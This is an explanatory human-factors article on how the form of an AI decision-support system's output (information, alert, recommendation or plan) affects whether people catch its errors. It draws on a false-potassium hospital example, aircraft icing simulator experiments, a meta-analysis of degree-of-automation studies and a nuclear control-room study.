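# Types of output from AI decision-support systems, and how the consequences of error differ between them

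## Kinds of output and kinds of error

A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide but leaves the decision, at least formally, to that person. Doctors use such systems to interpret tests, pilots to avoid other aircraft, grid operators to keep track of power lines, and military staffs to follow ships. Some of this software learned its task from data. Much of the rest applies fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Supporting decisions also seems to be the usual job of AI where mistakes can kill: Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, found it to be the most common primary role of the AI in the studies they reviewed. (Only 13 of the 481 papers that their search turned up met their criteria, so this is a thin basis for a census.)

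All AI decision-support systems are sometimes wrong, and the consequences depend a good deal on the form in which the wrong answer reaches the user. A doctor who reads a wrong number in a column of results is in a different position from one who receives an instruction to treat, even when the same mistake caused both. Most of what these systems produce falls into five output types.

| Output type | What the user receives | Example | Nearest stage in the four-stage model |
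|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory information | Facts, estimates, scores or text to weigh, with no action attached | A blood result, or a percentage risk of stroke | Information acquisition or analysis |
| Situation picture | A display or report that combines data into an account of what is happening or about to happen | A map of the load on every power line in a region | Information analysis |
| Alert | A signal that interrupts because a monitored condition seems to hold | A pager message about possible sepsis | Acquisition and analysis together |
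| Recommended action | One specific thing to do next, chosen by the system and offered for acceptance | A drug and a dose | Decision selection |
| Optimised plan | Linked actions that score best on a stated objective under stated constraints | New routes for all the flights that a storm has delayed | Decision selection, many times over |

Despite its name, a "resolution advisory" in a cockpit counts as a recommended action rather than advisory information, which names no action. It is an instruction to climb or descend.

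### The four-stage model, and where it fits badly

The last column of the table comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition (collecting data), information analysis (working out what the data mean), decision and action selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). Each class has levels ranging from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level in each. In decision and action selection, for example, software at a low level might list four treatments and leave the doctor to choose, while software at a higher level offers one. The total amount of work the system does in place of the person, across all four classes, is usually called the degree of automation.

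In principle, decision support excludes the fourth class of output, but a plan that takes effect unless somebody objects within a minute nearly belongs to it.

The model classifies functions inside a machine, while the five output types describe what a person receives, so the two do not match exactly. An alert falls into two of the model's classes because it needs both data and a judgement on the data. Whoever set the alert's threshold also chose how many false alarms (alerts with no real event behind them) to accept in order to avoid one miss (a real event with no alert). That choice weighs the consequences of one error against those of the other, which looks more like decision selection than analysis. Optimised plans share a class with single recommended actions, but their errors behave differently, because the actions in a plan depend on one another and a mistake about one changes the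 rest.

Products also rarely produce only one type of output. A hospital laboratory system may print a number, flag it as critical and attach a comment about treatment. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 13 tasks that AI performs in medical trials, including predicting, scoring, summarising and recommending. They had to allow a single trial to be classified under several tasks.

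Information can become a recommendation without any change to the software. BMJ Best Practice's *Urgent considerations*, a reference page for clinicians, specifies a treatment for any blood potassium of 6.5 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) or more. On a ward that follows such a rule, a printed result of "6.8" is close to an order to treat. Classification should therefore apply to the output as a particular user encounters it, because a single classification for a whole product will usually be too coarse. Regulators also have to classify these outputs, and US medical-software law and European rules divide them differently.

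### One wrong potassium result

A hypothetical patient with kidney failure comes to hospital for dialysis. The patient's true blood potassium is 3.8 mmol/L, within the normal range of about 3.5 to 5.0. But some red blood cells, which hold a lot of potassium, burst in the sample tube, so the laboratory system records 6.8. A real 6.8 would be an emergency, because potassium at that level can stop the heart. Doctors call the bursting haemolysis and the false result pseudohyperkalaemia. *A paradigmatic case of haemolysis and pseudohyperkalemia in blood gas analysis* names haemolysis as the most frequent cause of pseudohyperkalaemia, and *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites one emergency department where 32% of samples had some degree of haemolysis. So this is an ordinary kind of error, although most haemolysed samples will not be this far out.

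Suppose first that the system presents the 6.8 as advisory information, in a column under the earlier weeks' results of 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, so the jump is obvious. The doctor can check the laboratory's haemolysis index (a measure of how much the sample has broken down), examine the patient, record an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) and send another sample. The display doesn't recommend an action, so the doctor has to interpret the number before acting, and that leads them to compare it with the earlier results.

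A situation picture makes an individual reading harder to check. On a ward display that combines potassium with blood pressure, urine output and other measurements, the patient's tile turns red and reads "deteriorating". If the tile opens on a click, the doctor can find the potassium reading of 6.8 and ask whether one odd value has skewed the overall assessment. From across the room, the doctor sees only the red tile and can't tell whether the patient has five bad signs or one faulty blood sample.

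When the output is an alert, the same error reaches the doctor's phone during another consultation as the message "critical potassium, 6.8". The doctor sees it sooner, which would matter a great deal if the result were correct. But the message appears separately from the earlier results, and the interruption pushes the doctor towards asking how fast to respond rather than whether the patient is ill.

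Then the software recommends a treatment, an infusion of insulin and glucose, which drives potassium out of the blood and into cells. BMJ Best Practice advises this at a potassium of 6.5 or above, with or without toxic changes on the ECG, and reserves intravenous calcium for patients whose ECG is abnormal. There is good reason to give insulin regardless of the ECG, but a normal ECG is also one of the doctor's better clues that a result is false, and software that follows the guidance would recommend insulin anyway. If the patient's potassium is really 3.8, insulin can push it dangerously low. Insulin can also cause low blood sugar, and the Northern Ireland hyperkalaemia guideline, published by the region's health-care regulator, RQIA, changed its advice on glucose monitoring because of that risk. The doctor can still go back and check the potassium result, but has to decide to leave a screen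 that now shows a drug, a dose and a button.

Last, a scheduling system reads the 6.8 and reorders the day's dialysis. It moves the patient to the first free machine this morning and moves another patient, whose potassium really is high, to the evening. It also reschedules two nurses and an ambulance. Whoever approves the schedule sees names, times and machines, and every line looks reasonable. To catch the error, that person would have to ask why one line had changed and trace the change back to a blood sample. The error could now harm two people, one of whom had an accurate test. *A case of severe pseudohyperkalaemia due to muscle contraction* notes that false potassium results have led to unnecessary dialysis.

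The output type determines what the user sees only by default. A designer could show the potassium result and its recent history beside every line of the schedule that had moved, and could leave them out of an advisory display. But each step from the column of results to the schedule answers more of the question for the doctor, and unless the designer takes care to include the evidence behind the answer, the display shows less of it at each step.

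### Acting on a wrong output, and waiting for one that never comes

A doctor who gives insulin because the system recorded a potassium of 6.8, when the true value was 3.8, makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output. If the true value is 6.8 and the system records 3.8, it sounds no alert, suggests no treatment and leaves the dialysis schedule unchanged. A doctor who does nothing because the system produced nothing makes an error of omission.

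The order of difficulty changes somewhat in the reversed case, when a dangerously high potassium is reported as normal. With alerts, recommendations and plans, the doctor then has nothing to doubt. A column of results still contains a 3.8, which somebody might query after seeing a weak patient with a strange ECG. Even that may not happen, because severe hyperkalaemia, as RQIA warns, can cause vague symptoms or none before the heart stops. For the same reason, doctors cannot simply learn to distrust high readings, since waiting for proof is dangerous whenever the reading is right.

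Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Bach and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for favouring recommendations from automated sources over those from other sources, and they list it beside related habits such as putting too much weight on an explanation that looks authoritative. The idea is much older than present-day AI. In a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance as leading either to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, which correspond roughly to omission and commission. Automation bias is a fault in how someone reached a decision, so the outcome alone does not reveal it. A doctor who looks at the earlier results, has no time for a second test and treats a probable emergency may be wrong without having been biased.

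Situation awareness helps explain why output types should differ in this respect. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition of it as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A column of results supplies material for perception and leaves the doctor to do the understanding and projecting. A situation picture supplies all three ready-made. A recommended action lets a person act without any of them, and someone who does so has little to compare a wrong recommendation with.

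### Putting a number on the difference

Let p be the chance that a given error occurs in one use of the system, d the chance that somebody catches it in time, and c the harm if nobody does and the user acts on it. The expected harm from that error is then

p × (1 − d) × c.

Two hypothetical systems are each wrong once in 100 uses, and each uncaught error causes the same harm, c. Users of the first system catch 80% of its errors, so the expected harm per use is 0.01 × 0.2 × c, or 0.002c. Users of the second catch 40%, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.6 × c, or 0.006c. The systems would score the same on any test of accuracy, but the second causes three times the expected harm. To match the first through accuracy alone, the second would have to be wrong only once in 300 uses.

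The older measure of risk is the probability of failure times its cost. The measure here also multiplies by (1 − d). The four-stage model partly supports this addition, because Parasuraman and colleagues make effects on human performance the primary criterion for deciding what to automate, and treat reliability and the cost of consequences as secondary. Including d is a crude way to combine part of the first criterion with the other two in a single product.

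The formula applies to one kind of error at a time, and a fair comparison adds the kinds together. Suppose that the better system above also misses real emergencies, ten times more rarely than it makes its other mistake, but that silence gives users so little to go on that they catch only 10% of the misses, and that each uncaught miss does five times the harm. The misses then contribute 0.001 × 0.9 × 5c, or 0.0045c, more than twice as much as the commoner error. (These numbers are as invented as the others.)

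The arithmetic is only a rough guide, partly because p has a less clear meaning for a recommendation than for a potassium result, which is either close to the truth or not. The software and the doctor may agree that the potassium is 6.6 and still disagree about insulin, because one gives more weight to the risk of low blood sugar and the other to the risk of cardiac arrest. No later measurement will settle which of them was wrong. Recommendations and plans always involve weighing risks in this way, so their error rates depend on whose priorities are used to judge them.

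The formula also leaves out the burden of catching errors. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* points out that repeat tests mean more blood draws, longer stays and busier staff. A ward where staff doubted every result could have an excellent d and still serve its patients badly.

The values of p and d are not independent. The National Academies quote what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. Suppose engineers halve the first system's error rate, from one in 100 to one in 200, and its users then catch 60% of errors instead of 80% because they see so few. The expected harm is 0.005 × 0.4 × c = 0.002c, the same as before.

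### What decides whether anyone catches the error

Time is the most obvious influence on d. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement, the US-based Human Factors and Ergonomics Society asks designers of safety-critical systems to allow people time to decide and act, plus time to recover from the inattention that develops when automation runs smoothly. But having time is separate from having evidence. Someone reviewing the dialysis schedule may have an hour to object but no evidence on the page to base an objection on. A doctor can have everything they need one click away from an alert, even if they must respond within a minute.

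Workload also affects how well people monitor automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley, as do the automation's reliability and consistency. A doctor who can look up the earlier potassium results when treating one patient will look up only some of them when treating thirty and handling a queue of alerts.

Independent evidence is harder to get than it sounds. *Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram* (Kammawal and Kamawal, 2026) describes a real counterpart of the invented patient. An elderly man came in tired and eating little, and his potassium measured 7.1 mmol/L. A repeat test gave 7.4, which seemed to confirm the first result, although he had no symptoms of high potassium and his kidney tests and ECG were normal. His white-cell count pointed to the error: it was about 170 billion per litre, against a normal maximum of 11 billion. Fragile white cells were breaking up while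 the laboratory processed each sample, so repeating the procedure repeated the error. The doctors then used a bedside blood-gas analyser, which tests whole blood without clotting or spinning it, and it gave 4.3. They withheld treatment and the patient stayed well.

Repeating the test, then, added almost nothing to d, while changing the method settled the question. But the bedside machine is not always the better check. *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results* explains that blood-gas analysers cannot detect haemolysis, the bursting of red cells, while central laboratory analysers routinely measure it. When red cells have burst, as in the invented case, the quick recheck could also mislead. A check is independent only with respect to a particular kind of error, so the user needs some idea of what that error might be.

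The same caution applies to the user's own judgement. According to HFES, people who see an AI recommendation tend to anchor on it and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so their check is not independent of the recommendation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model. How much the AI's assistance helps depends on how far its information overlaps with what the person already knows, and when the overlap is large enough, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The model assumes an idealised decision-maker with one particular bias, but the result fits the case of the man with the 7.4, whose second test would have made things worse if his doctors had counted it as independent evidence.

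One remedy for anchoring is to have the person judge before seeing the AI's answer. The output types and the four stages do not specify this order, and it is the main thing that Gomez and colleagues (2025) add in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*. They reviewed 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions and sorted the 131 sequences of interaction they found into patterns. In 67 sequences, the AI's answer appeared together with the problem, which they call AI-first assistance. In 28, the person made a provisional judgement before seeing the answer (AI-follow). In 16, the AI gave the user material that did not directly answer the question, much like advisory information (secondary assistance). Real medical trials may use AI-first assistance even more often. Woolley and colleagues put 13 of their 15 trials in that group, though they had picked the 15 for variety and found the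 order of events hard to establish from trial records.

A doctor who makes a judgment before seeing the AI's output has something to compare with a wrong output, which should raise d. However, Gomez and colleagues cite a clinical imaging experiment in which participants who had committed to a provisional diagnosis rarely revised it when the AI disagreed. This reluctance protects against the AI's mistakes but can also lead doctors to reject its help when it is right. The formula omits that loss because it counts only the system's errors.

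## Aircraft icing: a status display against a command display

In *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran an experiment similar to the potassium comparison, using 27 commercial pilots in a flight simulator and a simulated aircraft that iced up. Nine pilots had a status display, a small situation picture that showed where the ice was. Another nine had a command display, which recommended what to do about the ice. Both displays were sometimes wrong. The remaining nine pilots flew without an aid, as a baseline.

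The experiment was part of a larger project described in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002). The team, which included Sarter, wanted to build a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) that would work out from an aircraft's behaviour how badly ice was affecting it. Sarter and Schroeder controlled when the aid was right or wrong instead of testing that network on their pilots. Their results are therefore about how people use displays, and would apply to any aid with the same outputs, whether or not it learned from examples.

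Pilots have good reason to want help with ice, because its effects on an aircraft are hard to sense. In October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 rolled out of control in icing near Roselawn, Indiana. Its flight recorder was logging 96 measurements, many of them relevant to the accident, but as Bragg and colleagues point out, the crew could not use that information in real time. The project team also surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said that they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Looking works poorly at night, and pilots cannot always see the tail. (The team had sent out 6,407 questionnaires, so about 6% of pilots answered, and they may not be typical.)

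### Why the location of the ice matters

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing loses lift. Ice makes the wing stall at a shallower angle and a higher speed than the pilot expects. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, which reduces the angle, and adds power.

The tail can stall too. On most aircraft the horizontal tail pushes downwards to balance the nose's tendency to drop. If ice disrupts the airflow there, the downward push fails and the nose pitches down suddenly. According to *Weather Watch*, an article from AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association, the pilot should then pull the control column back, reduce power to idle and raise the flaps. The article calls these actions counterintuitive and warns that tail stalls are especially dangerous with the flaps extended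 and power increasing. The actions are nearly the reverse of the recovery from a wing stall, in which the pilot pushes forward and adds power, so using the recovery for one type of stall in the other makes it worse.

Stalls of this kind are rare, but Dow (2005) notes that icing has caused turboprop aircraft to stall, leading to loss of control. He argues that pilots would be better prepared if they had a broader understanding of what recovery might require.

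### Twenty approaches, about six of them with wrong information

Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches, following radio guidance down towards a runway. Eight involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tail, and four had no ice. The moving simulator reproduced symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls, which gave the pilots evidence independent of the display. Generally, a wing close to stalling shakes the whole aircraft, while pilots feel the effects of an iced tail through the control column.

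Sarter and Schroeder varied four conditions from one approach to another, so that each pilot experienced different versions of them:

- **Accuracy.** The aid was right 70% of the time overall, which leaves about six approaches in 20 with wrong information.
- **Familiarity.** Some icing conditions were familiar to the pilots and others were not. Pilots generally know wing stalls much better than tail stalls.
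- **Timing.** Icing began at different points. If it begins late in an approach, the pilot has less height in which to recover.
- **Autopilot use.** An autopilot can hide the symptoms by quietly correcting for them. FAA's *Small Airplanes*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, warns that in some aircraft it may mask a dangerous loss of airspeed unless the pilot watches closely.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing.

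Bragg and colleagues report that pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. The rate fell to about 18% with accurate information and rose to about 89% with inaccurate information. These figures do not separate the two displays, so they show how much inaccurate information increased stalls but not how much of the increase came from commands. The opposite recoveries probably explain why the 89% rate is so high, since a pilot who believed the wrong information had a reason to do what would aggravate the stall.

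The three rates also allow a rough estimate of how accurate an aid has to be before it is worth having. If r is the proportion of approaches on which the aid is right, the overall stall rate with the aid is

18.08r + 88.89(1 − r) per cent.

At the experiment's reliability of 70%, this comes to about 39%, compared with 30% for pilots who had no aid. The aid therefore did harm on balance, and it would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The calculation assumes that the aid's reliability would not change how pilots respond to right or wrong information, which is unlikely to be quite true.

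### Why a wrong command might be harder to catch

Suppose ice has formed on the tail and the aid wrongly places it on the wing. A pilot with the status display sees the wing marked and has to recall the recovery for a wing stall before acting. Meanwhile, the control column is shaking, which doesn't fit a wing stall. The pilot might notice the mismatch when comparing the diagnosis with the feel of the aircraft, or when choosing a response.

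A pilot with the command display sees only the recovery for a wing stall. They can push forward and add power without judging where the ice is. To catch the system's mistake, they would have to infer the diagnosis from the recommended action and check it against what they can feel, while the aircraft is close to the ground.

This would also explain the effect of familiarity. Pilots who know what a tail stall feels like may recognise one even if the display is wrong. Those without that experience will find it hard to object to a wrong command, but they would also gain most from a right one, so commands are most attractive where pilots are least able to check them.

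The explanation is plausible, but stall rates alone can't confirm it, because they show how an approach turned out, not whether the pilot compared the display with anything. Speed could account for some of the difference. If a command lets pilots act sooner, they may act before the shaking is strong enough to contradict it. Showing the diagnosis next to the command should help if pilots are skipping the diagnosis, but it might not if they are acting before the evidence arrives.

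With only two locations and one standard recovery for each, a well-trained pilot could turn "ice on the tail" into an action almost automatically. The status display would then work much like a command, as a printed potassium of 6.8 does on a ward with a fixed treatment rule. That should narrow the gap between the displays, but a gap still appeared, perhaps because few pilots had practised tail-stall recovery enough for it to become automatic. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that pilots routinely check a display against the aircraft's behaviour, since relatively few mentioned cues such as falling airspeed, a need for more power or odd trim adjustments by the autopilot.

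### Small groups, expected ice and an unreliable aid

The experiment's comparison of accurate and inaccurate information is stronger than its comparison of the two displays, because the same pilots experienced both kinds of information, while a different group of nine used each display. Each pilot flew many approaches, but one unusually good or bad pilot could still shift a group's average noticeably. Random assignment guards against deliberate imbalance but can't guarantee that groups this small are evenly matched. The evidence that wrong aids do harm is therefore firmer than the evidence that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status information.

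The pilots in the simulator also had good reason to expect ice, which was present on 16 of their 20 approaches. In the survey, pilots describing their worst real encounters reported a sudden onset and a rapid loss of performance. Expecting ice might have made the simulator pilots quicker to notice its symptoms, or more likely to believe whatever the aid showed them. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

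The most serious objection is that nobody would certify an icing aid that was wrong 30% of the time. With 99% accuracy, the formula above gives an overall stall rate of about 19%, far lower than without the aid. By this estimate, an aid could mislead almost every pilot when it failed and still prevent many more stalls than it caused.

But pilots who have just seen several wrong outputs in 20 approaches have good reason to be suspicious, unlike a pilot whose aid has been right for two years. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the second situation in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, which looked at the first failure after people had repeatedly used automation that worked. With its 30% error rate, the experiment therefore probably exaggerates how often pilots using a certified system would face a wrong command, and may underestimate how readily they would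 follow one. This is consistent with the National Academies' automation conundrum, that people become less likely to notice a problem as automation becomes more reliable.

The neural network in the Illinois project shows why even the 99% would be hard to establish. In computer simulations, its error in estimating the severity of icing exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a standard iced one at only 0.31% of the moments sampled. However, Bragg and colleagues attribute most of that accuracy to their model of the forces on the control surfaces, which may not be as accurate in practice. In real flights, turbulence appeared to distort some of the measurements that the method depended on. They also found that long atmospheric waves could reduce an aircraft's performance in a way that resembled icing. If such a wave led the network to report icing, the feel of the aircraft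 might not alert the pilot to the error, because the aircraft really would be flying worse than usual.

### The same contrast on military tasks

Two other experiments had similar results, which suggests that the icing result was not just due to an unusual sample of 27 pilots. However, both experiments involved settings that differ from a cockpit.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave participants a simulated task in which they had to identify aircraft and decide how to respond. Some received status information about an aircraft's identity, and others received a recommendation. Both kinds of aid helped when correct, but when the aid was wrong, performance suffered more among people who had received recommendations than among those who had received only status information. The task lacked the physical cues of the icing simulator, so if the same mechanism was at work,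 it cannot depend entirely on pilots feeling the aircraft shake. Having to decide how to respond to an identified aircraft may be enough to make some people check the identification again.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, asked 18 participants to choose which targets to engage and with which units. They compared one information aid, which organised the relevant data, with three decision aids that went further towards choosing an engagement. The aids were right on 80% or 60% of trials. Participants decided faster with reliable aids of either kind than they did manually.

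At 80% reliability, the aid's errors reduced the accuracy of decisions more with all three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, errors substantially reduced accuracy with both kinds, so the information aid no longer had the same advantage. This fits the icing experiment, where wrong status information also left pilots below the baseline. Leaving the choice to users gives some protection against a bad output, but less when the information they base it on is often wrong. Because the difference appeared with the more reliable aid, it is slight evidence against the idea that the problem with commands disappears as systems improve, although 80% is still well below the reliability of a certified system.

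The aids in these experiments were not modern learned systems, and the participants were not in danger. But the order of the steps that each output left to the person carries over to modern systems and dangerous settings. A later pooled analysis includes all three experiments, so it tests the pattern better than any one of them alone.

### Which display to install

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, this would rule out most commands in such work, since hardly any aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues draw a more qualified lesson from the same experiment, suggesting commands for problems that need an immediate response, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action, and status displays where a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the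 pilot has more time.

This advice is generally sensible, but its example of an urgent problem is a stall, and a stall on approach is both urgent and potentially fatal if the pilot does the wrong thing, so the two parts of the advice conflict. Resolving the conflict would require knowing how many stalls pilots avoid by acting a few seconds earlier and how many they cause by following wrong commands. The published rates do not separate these. The case for commands is clearer when two aircraft are seconds from colliding.

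For slower decisions, pilots may not have to choose between the two. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study of 32 professional pilots handling diversions, in which a crew has to decide whether to land at a different airport. The study compared AI recommendations with continuous support, which assists pilots throughout the decision instead of giving them an answer at the end. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations.

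## Pooled experiments and a dissenting nuclear control-room study

In the icing and military experiments, aids that recommended an action generally did more damage when they were wrong than aids that only gave information. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this pattern, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The more of a task automation takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) by three of them and Huiyang Li. It covers 18 experiments, including the three on icing and military tasks.

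### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

The experiments used very different tasks, such as flying simulated aircraft and supervising drones or industrial processes, and their measures ranged from reaction time to decision accuracy. Few of the original papers reported the effect sizes that a meta-analysis usually combines, so the 2014 team used ranks instead.

Within each experiment, the team ranked the versions of the aid by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. A version counted as more automated if it reached a later stage of the four-stage model or a higher level within a stage. They then ranked the same versions by how well people had performed with them, treating two versions as tied unless the difference in performance was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that runs from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no consistent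 relation) to −1 (the opposite order).

Suppose an experiment compares three versions of an aid, and people do best with the most automated one and equally well with the other two. There are three possible pairs of versions. Two pairs follow the ranking by automation, none contradicts it, and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is

2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

Several experiments in the pool have this value, with a plus or a minus sign. The value would be the same whether the most automated version saved people two seconds or two minutes, because ranks discard the size of a difference. Ranks can also hide a real difference completely, because a small experiment that fails to detect it produces a tie. The team acknowledged that they might have underestimated some trends for this reason.

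They then averaged the taus for each measure, weighting every experiment equally. They also did this separately for six experiments in which the more automated aids went beyond analysing information and selected an action, as the icing displays did.

| Measure | Average tau, all experiments with data | Average tau, experiments that crossed into action selection |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the aid working | +0.51 (16 experiments) | +0.68 (6) |
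| Taking over after the aid breaks down | −0.34 (9) | −0.90 (2) |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 (11) | about −0.24 (3) |

The team did not publish the −0.24, which is the average of their values for the individual experiments. (The same calculation gives +0.74 for routine performance instead of their +0.68, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

Across all the experiments, the benefit of automation is better established than its harm. The result for routine performance would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The results for taking over and situation awareness only just pass the conventional threshold, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05, and they come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double those values.

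The team gave most weight to the six experiments and concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation starts choosing actions for them. They explained this by the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people better remember what they produce themselves. Someone who has been choosing the actions should know the state of the system well enough to carry on alone. The team therefore advised designers who worry about operators having to take over from automation to keep operators involved in selecting actions. They also rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to have some drawback.

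### Two experiments behind the −0.90

The −0.90 measures what happened when an aid stopped working after a reliable period and people had to do the task by hand, which is different from what the icing result measures. A doctor whose treatment software goes blank is in that position and knows that the software has failed. If the software instead recommends insulin because of a false potassium result, the doctor has to realise that something is wrong before any skill at working without it becomes useful.

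The team instead counted errors of following wrong advice under situation awareness, reasoning that people who made them had not realised the automation was wrong. That category also included errors of omission and the results of questionnaires and direct tests of awareness, so it doesn't measure following wrong advice alone either.

Only two of the six experiments supplied a value for taking over. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published one in 2011, with a tau of −1.00, and the other in 2012, with a tau of −0.82. Their average is −0.91, which is evidently the source of the published −0.90. The participants in both experiments were students. Two experiments by one group are useful, but they can't show how consistently the result would appear elsewhere. Two of the three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis.

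These two experiments also account for much of the overall result. The average for the other seven experiments that measured taking over is only about −0.17. This contrast would be expected if crossing into action selection matters, but it would also appear if something else about the two experiments, such as the task or the training, made takeovers unusually hard. The team found the boundary by looking for patterns in results they already had. They also examined prior experience, the number of simultaneous tasks and display design, none of which seemed to make a difference. A search through several candidates is fairly likely to turn up one that fits the results.

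The icing experiment and the two military ones are among the six, but none contributed a value for taking over or for situation awareness, so the pilots who stalled after receiving wrong information did not affect the −0.90. The meta-analysis used the three experiments' results for routine performance and, in one case, for workload and a second task. The meta-analysis therefore adds little to what these experiments had already shown about wrong recommendations.

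The most relevant result is the −0.24 for situation awareness, which averages −0.71 from the 2012 experiment with zeros from two others. This only weakly supports the idea that people are worse at catching wrong advice when it is given as a recommended action. It is not strong evidence against the idea either, since a zero in this method may only mean that an experiment was too small.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

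Jamieson and Skraaning raised a different objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and those four showed no consistent pattern. For routine performance, the icing experiment gave the highest possible tau, an experiment with air force personnel gave −0.82, and the other two gave zero. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how well participants took over, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the meta-analysis might predict how students perform a laboratory task after a few hours' training, but doubted that it applied to complex work.

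They then tested experienced operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room, licensed crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Software guided them through the procedures at one of four settings, from manual work to a high degree of automation. At some point a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

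The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would have a lower workload but poorer situation awareness, and would handle the failure less well. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such difference in workload or in handling the failure, and situation awareness rose with automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides of a 2018 talk by the two, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Other researchers had run it in 2002, and Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data. The effect on situation awareness was large by the usual standards, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30% of the relevant variation (p = 0.05).

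The talk also covered an earlier experiment on a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient with no measurable effect on failures, awareness or workload. This would be a benefit without the expected drawback, but Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the software.

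More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt whether anyone can rank degrees of automation in a real plant. They tried to reproduce a classification from another experiment, in which specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Using technical records, they counted the actions of controllers, safety devices and automatic programs and measured how long each lasted. Different reasonable formulas put the scenarios in different orders, and almost any classification was possible. They also cite an FAA report on several airlines that had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. The airlines later dropped the levels because pilots combined the autopilot and other functions in ways that did not form a single scale.

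This objection weakens a general law about degrees of automation more than it weakens the icing comparison. Distinguishing a display that shows where the ice is from one that shows what the pilot should do doesn't require a scale of automation for the whole cockpit. But the objection does make it harder to apply a result from one workplace to another on the grounds that both involve a "high" degree of automation.

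### Whether the aid failed or the plant did

The most important objection in the 2020 reply by Wickens and colleagues is that the failure was in a valve, which was part of the plant, while the procedure software kept working. The equivalent in the potassium example would be a patient who really did have high potassium, treated by a doctor whose software was right. More help from a working aid should not make the doctor worse at treating a real emergency, and might well make the doctor better. A test of the lumberjack effect would need the procedure software to stop, suggest a wrong step or leave out a critical fact about the relief system.

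This seems right, and it means the nuclear study cannot show that highly automated aids fail safely. The study is still useful for judging aids that are working. An operator who relies heavily on such an aid might pay less attention to the plant and so be slower to deal with a plant fault, but the crews showed no sign of this.

Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between performance in normal conditions and performance after a failure, so data on only one of them cannot rule it out. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table lists a result of zero under routine performance for what seems to be the same experiment, but the 2019 article, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, says that the study included no routine measure. Performance with a working aid and a broken valve could reasonably be classed as either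 routine or failure performance, which is much the same disagreement as the one about what had failed.

A third problem is the small number of crews. Each condition had eight, and the same crews worked under more than one condition, which makes comparisons more sensitive than comparisons between separate groups. Even so, a study with eight crews per condition could easily miss a moderate difference in how well people handled the valve. Wickens and colleagues argue that researchers who claim there is no effect should report how large an effect their study could have detected.

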